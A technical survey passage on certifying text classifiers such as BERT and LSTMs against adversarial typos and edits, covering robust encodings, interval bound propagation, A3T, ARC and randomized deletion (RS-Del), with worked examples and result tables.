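The comparison understates the encodings' advantage. The search tried only a handful of the hundreds of permitted typos per word, so a better attack would probably lower the first three systems' scores further, while the 71.3% already accounts for every permitted typo.

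With agglomerative clusters, robust accuracy was 14.9 points below plain BERT's accuracy on clean text, and 10.1 of those points were lost even without typos. The loss on clean text varied by task: it was only 3.9 points on MRPC but 15.5 on MNLI, perhaps because a single word can determine whether one text implies another. On RTE, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing, so the guarantee is of little use there. On SST-2, it was 80.7%, while plain BERT scored 93.8% on clean text and 8.7% under attack.

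On SST-2, raising γ from 0 improved accuracy on clean text but widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first because the classifier regained useful distinctions between words, then fell because more typos moved words from one cluster to another.

### Scrambled letters

The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can rearrange the inner letters of each word in any order but make no other changes. A word's first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter together form a signature that no such rearrangement can change. Giving every string with the same signature the same encoding makes the classifier immune to these attacks. Some words still share an encoding, such as "form" with "from" and "trail" with "trial", but only when one is such a rearrangement of the other.

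Plain BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under a search for harmful rearrangements. With the signatures, Jones and colleagues obtained 81.4% on both clean text and the worst rearrangement. This protection lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points, less than half the drop from protecting against single edits.

The difference comes from whether the typos divide strings into separate groups. Rearrangements do, because if one string is a rearrangement of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is also a rearrangement of the third. A method can then treat each group as one input, as the canonicalization of look-alike characters does. With single edits, the groups overlap. "At" shares a typo with "abet" and "abet" with "about", but "at" and "about" share none. Any clustering must therefore either merge words that have no typo in common or let some typos change the encoding.

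### Edits outside the permitted set

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used their Charmer attack to find out how much the defences depend on the attacker's restrictions. They began with the rules above, along with a ban on editing words of fewer than four letters, and then lifted one rule at a time. The table gives the share of successful attacks on SST-2:

| Rule lifted | Typo corrector | Robust encoding |
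|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| No edits to words under four letters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| No second edit to the same word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First letter fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |

With all the rules lifted, every attack on either defence succeeded.

The clustering relies on the outer letters staying fixed. Under the original rules, "good" and "food" share no typo, so they may be placed in different clusters. An attacker who can change first letters can then change the encoding by turning one word into the other.

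Adding or deleting spaces causes a different problem, because the encoding function assumes the text is already divided into words. Adding a space inside "miserable" produces two strings, each with its own encoding, and deleting the space in "not good" produces one string that is probably out of vocabulary. The product of reachable encodings includes neither result. Lifting the lowercase rule would allow such edits, as well as capitals, digits and punctuation.

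The low figure for second edits is more encouraging, but it may be too low. Charmer picks one edit at a time, and most first edits leave the encoding unchanged, so the attack gets no indication of which word to edit again. A search over pairs of edits within a word, which the original guarantee doesn't cover, might succeed more often.

One could rebuild the clusters for a wider set of edits, but each added edit can connect more pairs of words in the graph, forcing a choice between more merging and less stability. For example, if first letters could change, "good", "food", "wood" and "hood" would all share typos. It is not known how much accuracy would remain, and changing the clusters would not solve the problem of spaces.

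Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training a more promising defence. It trains the network on examples that an attack produces. They trained BERT on SST-2 with single edits chosen by Charmer. The success rate of single-edit attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, and accuracy on clean text fell from 92.43% to 87.20%, compared with 83.94% for the robust encoding. This network needs no rule about outer letters or spaces. But its robustness is not proven, and results for adversarial training vary widely. In earlier experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, it raised BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. They drew their training examples at random from edits that fooled the network, whereas Charmer looks for the most damaging edit, which may explain part of the difference.

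### Names, context and later methods

Merging words is especially damaging to names. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about the quiz-show host Alex Trebek recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. The robust encoding changed "Trebek" to "think", "host" to "heart", "minor" to "mother" and "Los" to "less". A sentiment classifier can tolerate some of these changes, especially after training on encoded text, but a system that has to find the names in a text cannot, and the encoding did poorly when Nguyen and Chen tested it on that task.

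The example also shows the effect of ignoring context. A reader would have no doubt about "Los" next to "Angeles", but π receives one word at a time. FiRo, their alternative, looks up the vocabulary words within one edit of the input word, usually fewer than 100, and uses the words immediately before and after to choose among them. It then passes ordinary text to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

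To compare the methods, Nguyen and Chen made ten increasingly misspelled copies of each text. They measured how many words of the output matched the clean original, and how consistent the outputs for different copies were, with 1 as the best score on both:

| Method | Match with the original | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoding | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Typo corrector with an "unknown" symbol | 0.863 | 0.811 |
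| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

The first score somewhat underrates the robust encoding, because it counts every replacement by a cluster's representative as an error, even if the classifier has learned what the representative stands for. The second uses random typos, which are easier to withstand than typos chosen by an attacker. When the attacker could query the whole system, Nguyen and Chen found FiRo more accurate as long as few words were misspelled. With both classifiers trained on processed text, the robust encoding was more accurate than FiRo once the attacker could alter more than three words.

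FiRo has no certificate. Each output word depends on only three input words, so one could in principle list the possible outputs at each position and check their combinations. But with about 200 variants per word, three words have 8 million combinations, and Nguyen and Chen did not attempt this. Jones and colleagues had seen no basic conflict between context and robust encodings, and left designing a stable encoding that uses context as an open problem.

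Other methods drop the separate correction step. The method in *MockingBERT* (2022) trains a character-based word encoder jointly with the main model, so an ambiguous misspelling doesn't have to be resolved to a single word before classification. Some methods in the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) build worst-case perturbations into the training loss instead of adding misspelled texts. These approaches preserve more information than clusters do, but they let more distinct inputs reach the model, so the list of possible inputs is no longer short enough to check exactly. Huang and colleagues instead limit the number of edits in the whole text, which removes the need for fixed word boundaries, and prove their guarantee by sampling.

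## Interval bounds over programmable string transformations

Jones and colleagues could check every input that reached their classifier because the encoding left so few. Interval bound propagation also works when there are too many inputs to check individually. It encloses all the perturbed inputs in a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on every number the network receives. It then computes limits for each layer in turn, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbed input can change the prediction. The method is sound, but it is not complete because the limits are often wider than the range of values the network can produce.

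Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to typos in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They are a different group from the one that wrote *RS-Del*.

### Pushing a box through a network

Two rules are enough for many networks. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. If every input lies between its limits l and u, the outputs lie between

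W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

because a positive weight contributes least when its input is lowest, and a negative weight when its input is highest. A ReLU, max(0, z), never falls as z rises, so it is enough to apply it to both limits. The interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.

As an example, take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

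Let the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the other class's, be h₁ − h₂ + 3. The rules give these limits:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Margin | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | 2 − 0 + 3 = 5 |

The calculated margin is always positive, so the prediction has a certificate. But the true margin only ranges from 3 to 4. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and no single input produces both. If the constant were 1 instead of 3, the calculated margin would range from −1 to 3, so the prediction would have no certificate even though the true margin would never fall below 1.

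These losses build up with depth. Suppose a layer only rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. The set of possible values keeps its size, but the upright box around it becomes √2 times as wide. After twelve such layers, the calculated box is 64 times too wide.

### Why a box around the text is useless

A character's embedding is the vector that represents it in the network. The obvious box covers, at each position, the embeddings of all the characters that could appear there. If the attacker may replace one character of "cat", any of the three positions could change, so the box must allow every letter in all three. It then contains all 17,576 three-letter strings, not just the 76 that the attacker can reach.

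Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that this always happens when any character may replace any other. The box then contains every text of the same length, so a certificate would require the network to assign them all to the same class. Many methods for word substitutions avoid the problem by limiting each word to a short list of synonyms, which keeps the box small even if every word changes.

Letting an attacker substitute any word does no harm at positions that don't affect the right answer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, and let the attacker replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Interval bounds certified all 1,000 test sequences, each at most ten words long. In a film review or a news story, however,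 every position can affect the right answer.

### Enlarging the hull of single edits

Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the box around the text with a convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them. For a budget of one substitution, the points are the original text and all the texts that differ from it in one character. These are easy to list, but the list for a budget of δ substitutions would be too long, so they reused the one-substitution points and moved each one δ times as far from the original.

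An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why this works. The text is "ab", and the attacker may replace "a" with its keyboard neighbour "z" and "b" with its neighbour "g". Suppose each letter's embedding is a single number, with a = 1, z = 2, b = 3 and g = 5. Then "ab" is the point (1, 3), and the single edits "zb" and "ag" are (2, 3) and (1, 5). The triangle between these three points does not contain "zg", which is (2, 5). Doubling the distances from "ab" moves the other two corners to (3, 3) and (1, 7), and "zg" is halfway between them.

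The general argument is just as short. Let x be the original text and let d₁ to d_k be the changes that k single edits make to its embeddings. If the edits affect separate positions, making all of them gives the point x + d₁ + … + d_k. The enlarged corners are vᵢ = x + δdᵢ, so the same point equals

(1 − k/δ) x + (1/δ)(v₁ + … + v_k)

When k is at most δ, this is a weighted average of x and the corners, with no negative weights, so it lies in the hull.

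An affine function takes its highest and lowest values over a hull at the corners, so running the first layer on each corner and recording the extremes gives its bounds without constructing the hull. The ordinary interval rules apply to later layers. The hull can give much tighter bounds than a box around the text. Suppose a unit sums contributions from 100 characters, and one substitution changes its value by at most 1. The box would let the unit change by 100, while the hull for three substitutions lets it change by 3.

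A drawback is that the hull also contains points that correspond to no text, such as (3, 3) in the example, and there are more of them as the budget grows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the method computes its box only after the pooling layer, which combines the values from all positions, so everything before that layer must run once for each single edit. The remaining layers need two passes whatever the budget, one for the lower limits and one for the upper.

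### Training a network to be certifiable

On networks trained in the usual way, the interval bounds were too loose to certify most texts. Huang and colleagues therefore included the bounds in training. They minimised

κ · ℓ(scores, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst scores, y)

where y is the true class and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The "worst scores" combine the lower limit for the true class with the upper limits for all others. Training started with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually reduced κ to 0.25.

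They compared this with ordinary training, training on random typos, and training on examples from the HotFlip attack. The attacker could make up to three substitutions in an SST-2 sentence or two in an AG-News story. The robust accuracies come from trying every permitted string:

| Training | SST-2: clean | SST-2: HotFlip | SST-2: robust | AG-News: clean | AG-News: HotFlip | AG-News: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
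| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST-2, training on HotFlip examples made the network resistant to HotFlip but left it vulnerable to other typos. For example, HotFlip missed the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which turned a negative prediction positive. With interval training, accuracy under attack and robust accuracy were the same. Interval training lowered accuracy on clean text by 5.6 points on SST-2 and 1.9 on AG-News.

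These results are strong, but they hold against a weak attacker, who could replace each character with only one other, a neighbouring key. An attacker who can use any letter of the alphabet has many more options, and the hull around them is correspondingly larger.

The size of the hull matters because a mistyped character's embedding can be far from the original's. In experiments with synonyms, Huang and colleagues switched to word vectors that place synonyms close together, and the share of sentences that interval bounds could certify rose by up to 33.2%, even for networks with ordinary training. They tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added.

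### A language for describing edits

A keyboard slip is only one kind of typo. Zhang and colleagues wanted developers to be able to define their own perturbation sets, so they designed a small language for the purpose. A specification has the form

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

where each T is a string transformation and each δ is its budget, the number of times the attacker may use it. A transformation has two parts, a pattern that picks out pieces of the text and a rewrite rule that lists what may replace each piece. To describe swaps of adjacent vowels, the pattern matches any two vowels in a row and the rule reverses them. For deletions, the pattern matches any character and the rule returns the empty string.

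Suppose one transformation swaps adjacent vowels, another replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and each has a budget of 1. "This house is nice" then has six versions, including the original, because "house" may become "huose" and "nice" has three forms. The pieces that the transformations match must not overlap, and all rewrites apply to the original text, so a swap cannot turn an inserted "pleasant" into "plaesant".

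This condition allows Zhang and colleagues to use the enlarged hull for more than substitutions. They list every text that one use of a single transformation can produce, then enlarge the hull of these texts by the total budget δ₁ + … + δₙ. The proof is the same as above and requires the edits to be at separate positions. But the enlarged hull doesn't enforce a separate budget for each transformation, so when one swap and one substitution are allowed, it also contains the texts with two swaps or two substitutions.

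### Insertions and deletions

The hull works only for edits that preserve the text's length, such as substitutions and swaps. A deletion moves every later character one place to the left, and padding the end with blanks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the letters of "abcd" are the numbers 1 to 4 and a blank is 0. After any single deletion, the third position holds "c" or "d", so every point in the enlarged hull has at least 3 there, however large the budget. Deleting two letters leaves a blank in that position, so the resulting text lies outside the hull. For this reason, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could adapt interval bounds to the Levenshtein distance only at radius 1.

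A3T, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, searches among the edits that it cannot enclose in a hull and keeps the two altered versions of each training text that do the most damage. It then builds a hull around each version to cover the remaining edits, and trains on the worst-case loss from the interval bounds. In the character experiments, the hull covered only substitutions by neighbouring keys. A3T searched over insertions, deletions and swaps, although the hull could have covered swaps too.

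The search may miss a harmful deletion, while the hull includes points that don't correspond to any text. The training loss can therefore be lower or higher than the true worst case, and A3T provides no certificates. Zhang and colleagues instead measured robust accuracy by enumeration. On AG-News, the attacker could make two edits of each type within the first 30 or 35 characters. On SST-2, the attacker could make only one edit of each type, but anywhere in the text.

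Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the search, one that uses HotFlip and one that checks all the candidates. The table gives robust accuracy with the full search:

| Substitutions combined with | Ordinary training | HotFlip examples | A3T | Gain of A3T over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, AG-News | 60.1% | 84.9% | 86.8% | 26.7 points |
| Deletions, AG-News | 62.5% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 23.7 points |
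| Insertions, AG-News | 59.0% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 27.5 points |
| Swaps, SST-2 | 23.0% | 34.8% | 48.7% | 25.7 points |
| Deletions, SST-2 | 25.8% | 38.0% | 44.8% | 19.0 points |
| Insertions, SST-2 | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.2% | 30.8 points |

On AG-News, training on HotFlip examples achieved most of the improvement, and A3T added only 2 to 4 points. A3T's accuracy on clean text stayed within a point of the ordinary network's 87.5%. On SST-2, A3T's advantage over training on HotFlip examples was larger, at 7 to 22 points, but accuracy on clean text fell from 77.0% to between 70.2% and 72.5%.

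A3T's robust accuracy on SST-2 is low despite the gains. The task has two classes of about equal size, so a classifier that labels every sentence positive has a robust accuracy of about 50%. A3T did worse than that against swaps and deletions, and only slightly better against insertions. It is still more useful than the constant classifier because it labels most unaltered sentences correctly, but it offers little benefit to anyone who needs correct answers under attack.

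Swaps and substitutions both preserve length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train with the hull alone, without search. On AG-News, robust accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with A3T. On SST-2, it was 47.0%, close to A3T's 48.7%, but accuracy on clean text dropped to 58.8%. The hull was apparently so large that the network could satisfy the bounds only by losing most of its ability to distinguish the classes.

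### Certifying a recurrent network position by position

A3T also requires the first layer to be affine, which excludes recurrent networks. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) turned to these next in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, and found that the design of recurrent networks makes insertions and deletions much easier to handle. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one symbol at a time, updates a vector of numbers called its state after each symbol, and classifies the text from the final state. It accepts text of any length, so a deletion doesn't leave it with the wrong number of positions.

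Their certifier is called ARC, for Abstract Recursive Certification. It exploits the fact that two strings with the same beginning lead to the same state up to the point where they differ. For deletions, let H(j, e) be the set of states that the LSTM can be in after the first j symbols of the original text, if the attacker has deleted e of them. Then

H(j, e) = {LSTM(xⱼ, h) for every h in H(j − 1, e)} ∪ H(j − 1, e − 1)

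The attacker either keeps symbol xⱼ, in which case the LSTM processes it, or deletes it, in which case the state doesn't change. Substitution adds a term in which the LSTM processes the replacement instead of xⱼ, and duplication adds one in which it processes xⱼ twice. Like a Levenshtein automaton, the method tracks a position and a number of edits.

The sets still grow quickly, so ARC replaces each one with a box and applies the interval rules to it. When two routes lead to the same position with the same number of edits, ARC joins their boxes into the smallest box that contains both. For example, joining the intervals 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives the interval 1 to 12, which includes the values between 2 and 10 that neither route can produce.

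Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "to the movie" as an illustration. The attacker may delete "to" or "the", and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", which makes nine possible strings. To follow the calculation with simple numbers, replace the LSTM with a unit that halves its state and adds the value of the next word. Let "to" be 1 and "the" be 2, and let the three forms of "movie" lie between 4 and 5. Starting from 0, the states are:

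| Original words dealt with | Nothing deleted | One word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| to | 1 | 0 |
| to the | 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
| to the movie | 5.25 to 6.25 | 4.5 to 6 |

The entry "1 to 2" combines two routes. Deleting "to" and reading "the" gives 2, while reading "to" and deleting "the" gives 1. The final state must lie between 4.5 and 6.25, and if the classifier gives the same answer throughout this range, all nine strings are certified. Filling in the table takes five state updates, while reading every string separately takes 21. In general, the number of updates grows in proportion to the text's length and to the product of the budgets, but the number of strings grows far faster.

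The grid also solves the problem of the useless box. Each box corresponds to a specific number of edits, so no path through the grid can exceed the edit budget.

### How much the LSTM certifier proves

All of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ARC concern edits to whole words. The attacker could delete words such as "the" and "of", duplicate words, or replace them with synonyms. The table shows the results for LSTMs on SST-2, with up to two edits of each type:

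| Permitted edits | Training | Clean | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| | HotFlip examples | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplications and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| | HotFlip examples | 82.5% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Deletions and duplications | Ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
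| | HotFlip examples | 84.4% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Here, too, whether a network can be certified depends on how it was trained. In the last group, the network trained on HotFlip examples was robust on 68.7% of the sentences, but ARC could not certify any of them. Training with ARC's bounds raised certified accuracy to 69.4% and true robust accuracy by 5.9 points, but lowered accuracy on clean text by 1.8 points.

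Zhang and colleagues then tested the network trained for two duplications and two synonyms while varying the number of edits allowed. With one edit of each type, ARC certified 63.7% of the sentences, 3.6 points below the robust accuracy. With three of each, it certified 49.5%, 12.4 points below. With five of each, the largest perturbation set had about 10 billion strings, too many to enumerate, but ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Checking the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average.

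They also compared ARC with POPQORN, a certifier for recurrent networks that uses tighter bounds than intervals. On 100 sentences with up to three synonym substitutions, POPQORN certified 28% for an ordinary network and ARC certified 5%. For a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, although POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes. Developers can use fast bounds throughout training, which can make up for their looseness.

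A symbol in the language can be a character as well as a word, so ARC could in principle certify a character-level LSTM against typos. It is unclear whether it would prove much. A text has several times as many characters as words, so the bounds have more steps in which to loosen. If an attacker may insert any character, the certifier must also use a box around the whole alphabet at that step, whereas duplicating a word adds no uncertainty about which word was inserted.

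*STR-Cert* (2024) provides some evidence that length matters. It certifies systems that read text in images against an attacker who changes pixels. For systems that use an LSTM to output characters one after another, the certification lost precision at every step, so longer words were harder to certify. A transformer that predicts all the characters at once avoided this loss, and its share of certified images fell less steeply as the permitted changes grew.

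### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound in other respects. Self-attention, the layer that lets positions influence each other, computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query and another's key determines how strongly the first draws on the second. The softmax function turns these strengths into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. When the input varies, both factors of each product vary, whereas a convolutional layer only multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights.

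In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first certifier for transformers. It replaces constant bounds with linear ones, which retain some information about how a quantity depends on the input. In the two-unit network above, intervals gave a lower bound of −2 for h₁ − h₂, whose true minimum is 0. For inputs in the box, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, and h₂ is at most ⅔(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), so h₁ − h₂ is at least ⅓(x₁ + x₂) − ⅔, which is never below −⅓. With this bound, the version of the network with the constant 1 would also receive a certificate.

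Products need linear limits of their own. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

Shi and colleagues use this lower limit and a matching upper one. Their certificates were significantly tighter than those from plain intervals, but a plane cannot closely follow a curved surface. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the lower limit on xy is exact when either is −1, but at x = y = 1 it is −3, while the product is 1.

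A second plane, based on the upper ends of the ranges, is exact at that corner and poor at the opposite one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Taking the higher plane at each point would be best, but the result has a fold, and the number of cases would multiply from layer to layer. They write the fold as a ReLU and use existing techniques to choose a good flat approximation for each text. In 1,400 tests on ten models, including the small transformer TinyBERT, this usually gave tighter results than Shi and colleagues' method but took longer. Softmax also loosens the bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for it, which increased the number of certified inputs for image classifiers and for a transformer on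 SST-2.

Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage, and none of this work yields a guarantee against typos. Liu and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, let the attacker move the vectors of chosen words by up to a small distance ε. This covers a replacement only if its vector lies within ε of the original, and it keeps the number of vectors fixed. But an insertion or deletion changes the number of characters, and in a model with a subword tokenizer even a single substitution can split one piece into several.

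## Randomized deletion: certificates from random thinning of the text

*RS-Del*, by Huang and colleagues, works with any classifier design because it only runs the classifier and counts its answers. Interval bounds, by contrast, must be computed through every layer of a network. *RS-Del* is a form of randomized smoothing, which earlier researchers developed mainly for images. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the majority class. A slightly different input produces similar noisy copies, so the vote can't shift much. For text, *RS-Del* uses random deletions as the noise.

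### Voting over thinned copies

A text is a sequence of elements, which may be characters, words or, in a computer file, bytes. RS-Del deletes each element independently with probability p, the deletion rate, and closes the gaps. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, then labels the thinned copy. S(x) is the probability that the base classifier assigns class y to a random thinned copy of x. The smoothed classifier gives x the class with the highest such probability, and μ is that highest probability.

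The text "claim free cash", with words as elements and p = 0.5, has eight equally likely thinned copies, from the full text to an empty one. If the base classifier labels a copy as spam whenever it contains "free" or "cash", six of the eight copies count as spam, so μ is 0.75.

Classifiers trained on complete texts usually do badly on such fragments. Huang and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on thinned texts.

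### Why deletions also cover insertions and substitutions

Randomized deletion can defend against insertions without inserting anything, because two similar texts often thin to the same copy. If a spammer changes "cash" to "c4sh", the two versions become identical whenever that word is deleted from both.

The general proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both texts. For "team" and "taem" it is "tem" (or, equally long, "tam"). Suppose x has a elements outside the common subsequence and another text x' has b. With probability p^a, the thinning removes all a of them from x, and what remains is a random thinning of the common subsequence. The same happens to x' with probability p^b. Let s be the share of class y among thinned copies of the common subsequence. Then

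S(x) ≤ p^a · s + (1 − p^a)

S(x') ≥ p^b · s

The first line assumes that every other copy of x gets class y, and the second that no other copy of x' does. Since S(x) is μ, combining the two lines to remove s gives

S(x') ≥ p^(b−a) · (μ − 1 + p^a)

After r substitutions, a and b both equal r, and the bound is

S(x') ≥ μ − 1 + p^r

Insertions and deletions weaken the guarantee no more than substitutions do. After r insertions, for example, the bound is p^r · μ, which is never smaller than the bound for r substitutions. The substitution formula therefore holds for every text within Levenshtein distance r.

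In the spam example, the bound allows the share to fall from 0.75 to 0.25 after one edit. It actually falls to 0.5, because half the copies still contain "free" and are classified as spam. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every base classifier, including one that relies only on the last word.

Certificates for images usually use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to find the worst possible base classifier exactly. Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance and accepted a bound that may be loose. It is probably not very loose, because RS-Del certified more files at every radius tested than an older method that masks elements at the same rate instead of deleting them. The older method's certificate covers only substitutions, but it is provably the best possible for its kind of noise.

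### From votes to a radius

With two classes, the prediction is safe as long as the share of y stays at or above one half. Solving μ − 1 + p^r ≥ ½ for r gives the certified radius

r = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log p ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the radius is 5. After five edits the share is still at least 0.540, but after six the bound is only 0.481.

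Even with a unanimous vote, no text can have a radius above 6 at this deletion rate, because the formula approaches log 0.5 / log 0.9 = 6.58 as μ approaches 1. The maximum radius is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so a larger radius requires deleting more of the text.

The proof also covers some edits beyond the certified radius. If the elements are characters, "team" and "taem" are two edits apart, but each has only one letter outside "tem", so a and b are both 1 and the swap counts for no more than a single substitution. A text with a certified radius of 5 is therefore safe against five separate swaps, even though their total Levenshtein distance is 10.

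The same votes certify more edits when the attacker can only insert. The possible originals are then the received text with some elements removed, so b is 0 and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − μ)/p^a. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bound stays above one half for up to 21 insertions, compared with 6 deletions when the attacker can only delete. This helps when the main threat to a spam filter is harmless words added to a message.

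### Estimating the votes

A text of n elements has 2^n deletion patterns, so nobody can compute μ exactly for a text of ordinary length. Huang and colleagues estimate it in two rounds. The base classifier first labels 1,000 thinned copies, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction. It then labels 4,000 fresh copies, and a standard statistical formula converts the count for that class into a lower limit on μ that holds with 95% confidence. The procedure abstains if this limit is below one half and otherwise uses it in the radius formula.

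Each certificate is therefore wrong with probability at most 5% over the random sampling. A stricter limit would reduce the certified radius little, if at all, when the votes are clear. With 4,000 unanimous votes, the lower limit on μ is 0.9993 at 95% confidence and 0.9983 at 99.9% confidence. At p = 0.9, both give the full radius of 6.

Sampling is a second source of error. The guarantee concerns exact vote shares, but a deployed system estimates them from a sample. If an attack lowers the right class's true share to 51%, that class still has the majority, but it may not have one among 1,000 random copies.

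The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a transformer much like BERT, in their experiments on news, reviews and email. One text took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU, depending on the dataset. Thinning shortens the copies, which reduces the running time. The masking method keeps them at full length and took 4.0 to 17.8 seconds.

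The marginal guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues avoids most of this computation. In their ImageNet experiment, it cut the total from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 choose the class and one computes the certificate. When they also ran the full certificate on every photograph that failed the quick test, the share that passed rose to 72.35%, slightly more than with the full certificate alone, but this took an average of 829 runs.

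### Malware: 128 bytes

Huang and colleagues first tested RS-Del on malware detection. Their base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file byte by byte. The attacker could insert, delete or replace any bytes. The table gives results for about 14,000 Windows files, half of them malicious:

| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling |
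|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every file within that distance would take more than 10^308 runs.

The median radius is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the votes were almost unanimous for a typical file. The deletion rate limited the radius, and the task's difficulty hardly mattered. Sampling alone could explain the one-byte gap at a 99.5% deletion rate, since even 4,000 unanimous votes are too few to prove a radius of 138.

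Surprisingly, a network can recognise malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the evidence in these files is redundant, or lies in properties that survive deletion, such as a file's size or how often each byte occurs. The files are also long, so a radius of 137 bytes was typically only about 0.06% of the file.

Owners of harmless files have little reason to want them flagged, so a defender can shift protection from harmless files to malicious ones. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious to 5% and adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certified radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones, while the rate of missed malware hardly changed. A defender could adjust a spam filter in the same way.

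Smoothing doesn't reliably help against attacks beyond the certified radius. One published attack overwrites unused parts of a file, typically about 35,000 bytes. Smoothing with a 97% deletion rate lowered the attack's success rate from 96.0% to 43.9% on one dataset but raised it from 57.9% to 85.3% on the other.

### Several classes and ordinary text

*CERT-ED* extends the method to more than two classes and applies it to text. With several classes, a winner can lead comfortably with less than half the votes, so Huang and colleagues also bound the runner-up. After r edits, the winner's share μ₁ can fall by at most 1 − p^r, and the runner-up's share μ₂ can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe while the lead, μ₁ − μ₂, is larger than twice this quantity, which gives

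r = ⌊ log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p ⌋

With two classes, μ₂ is 1 − μ₁ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. It can certify a larger radius when there are more classes. For example, if the winner has 70% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and p is 0.9, the radius is 3, while the two-class formula would give 2.

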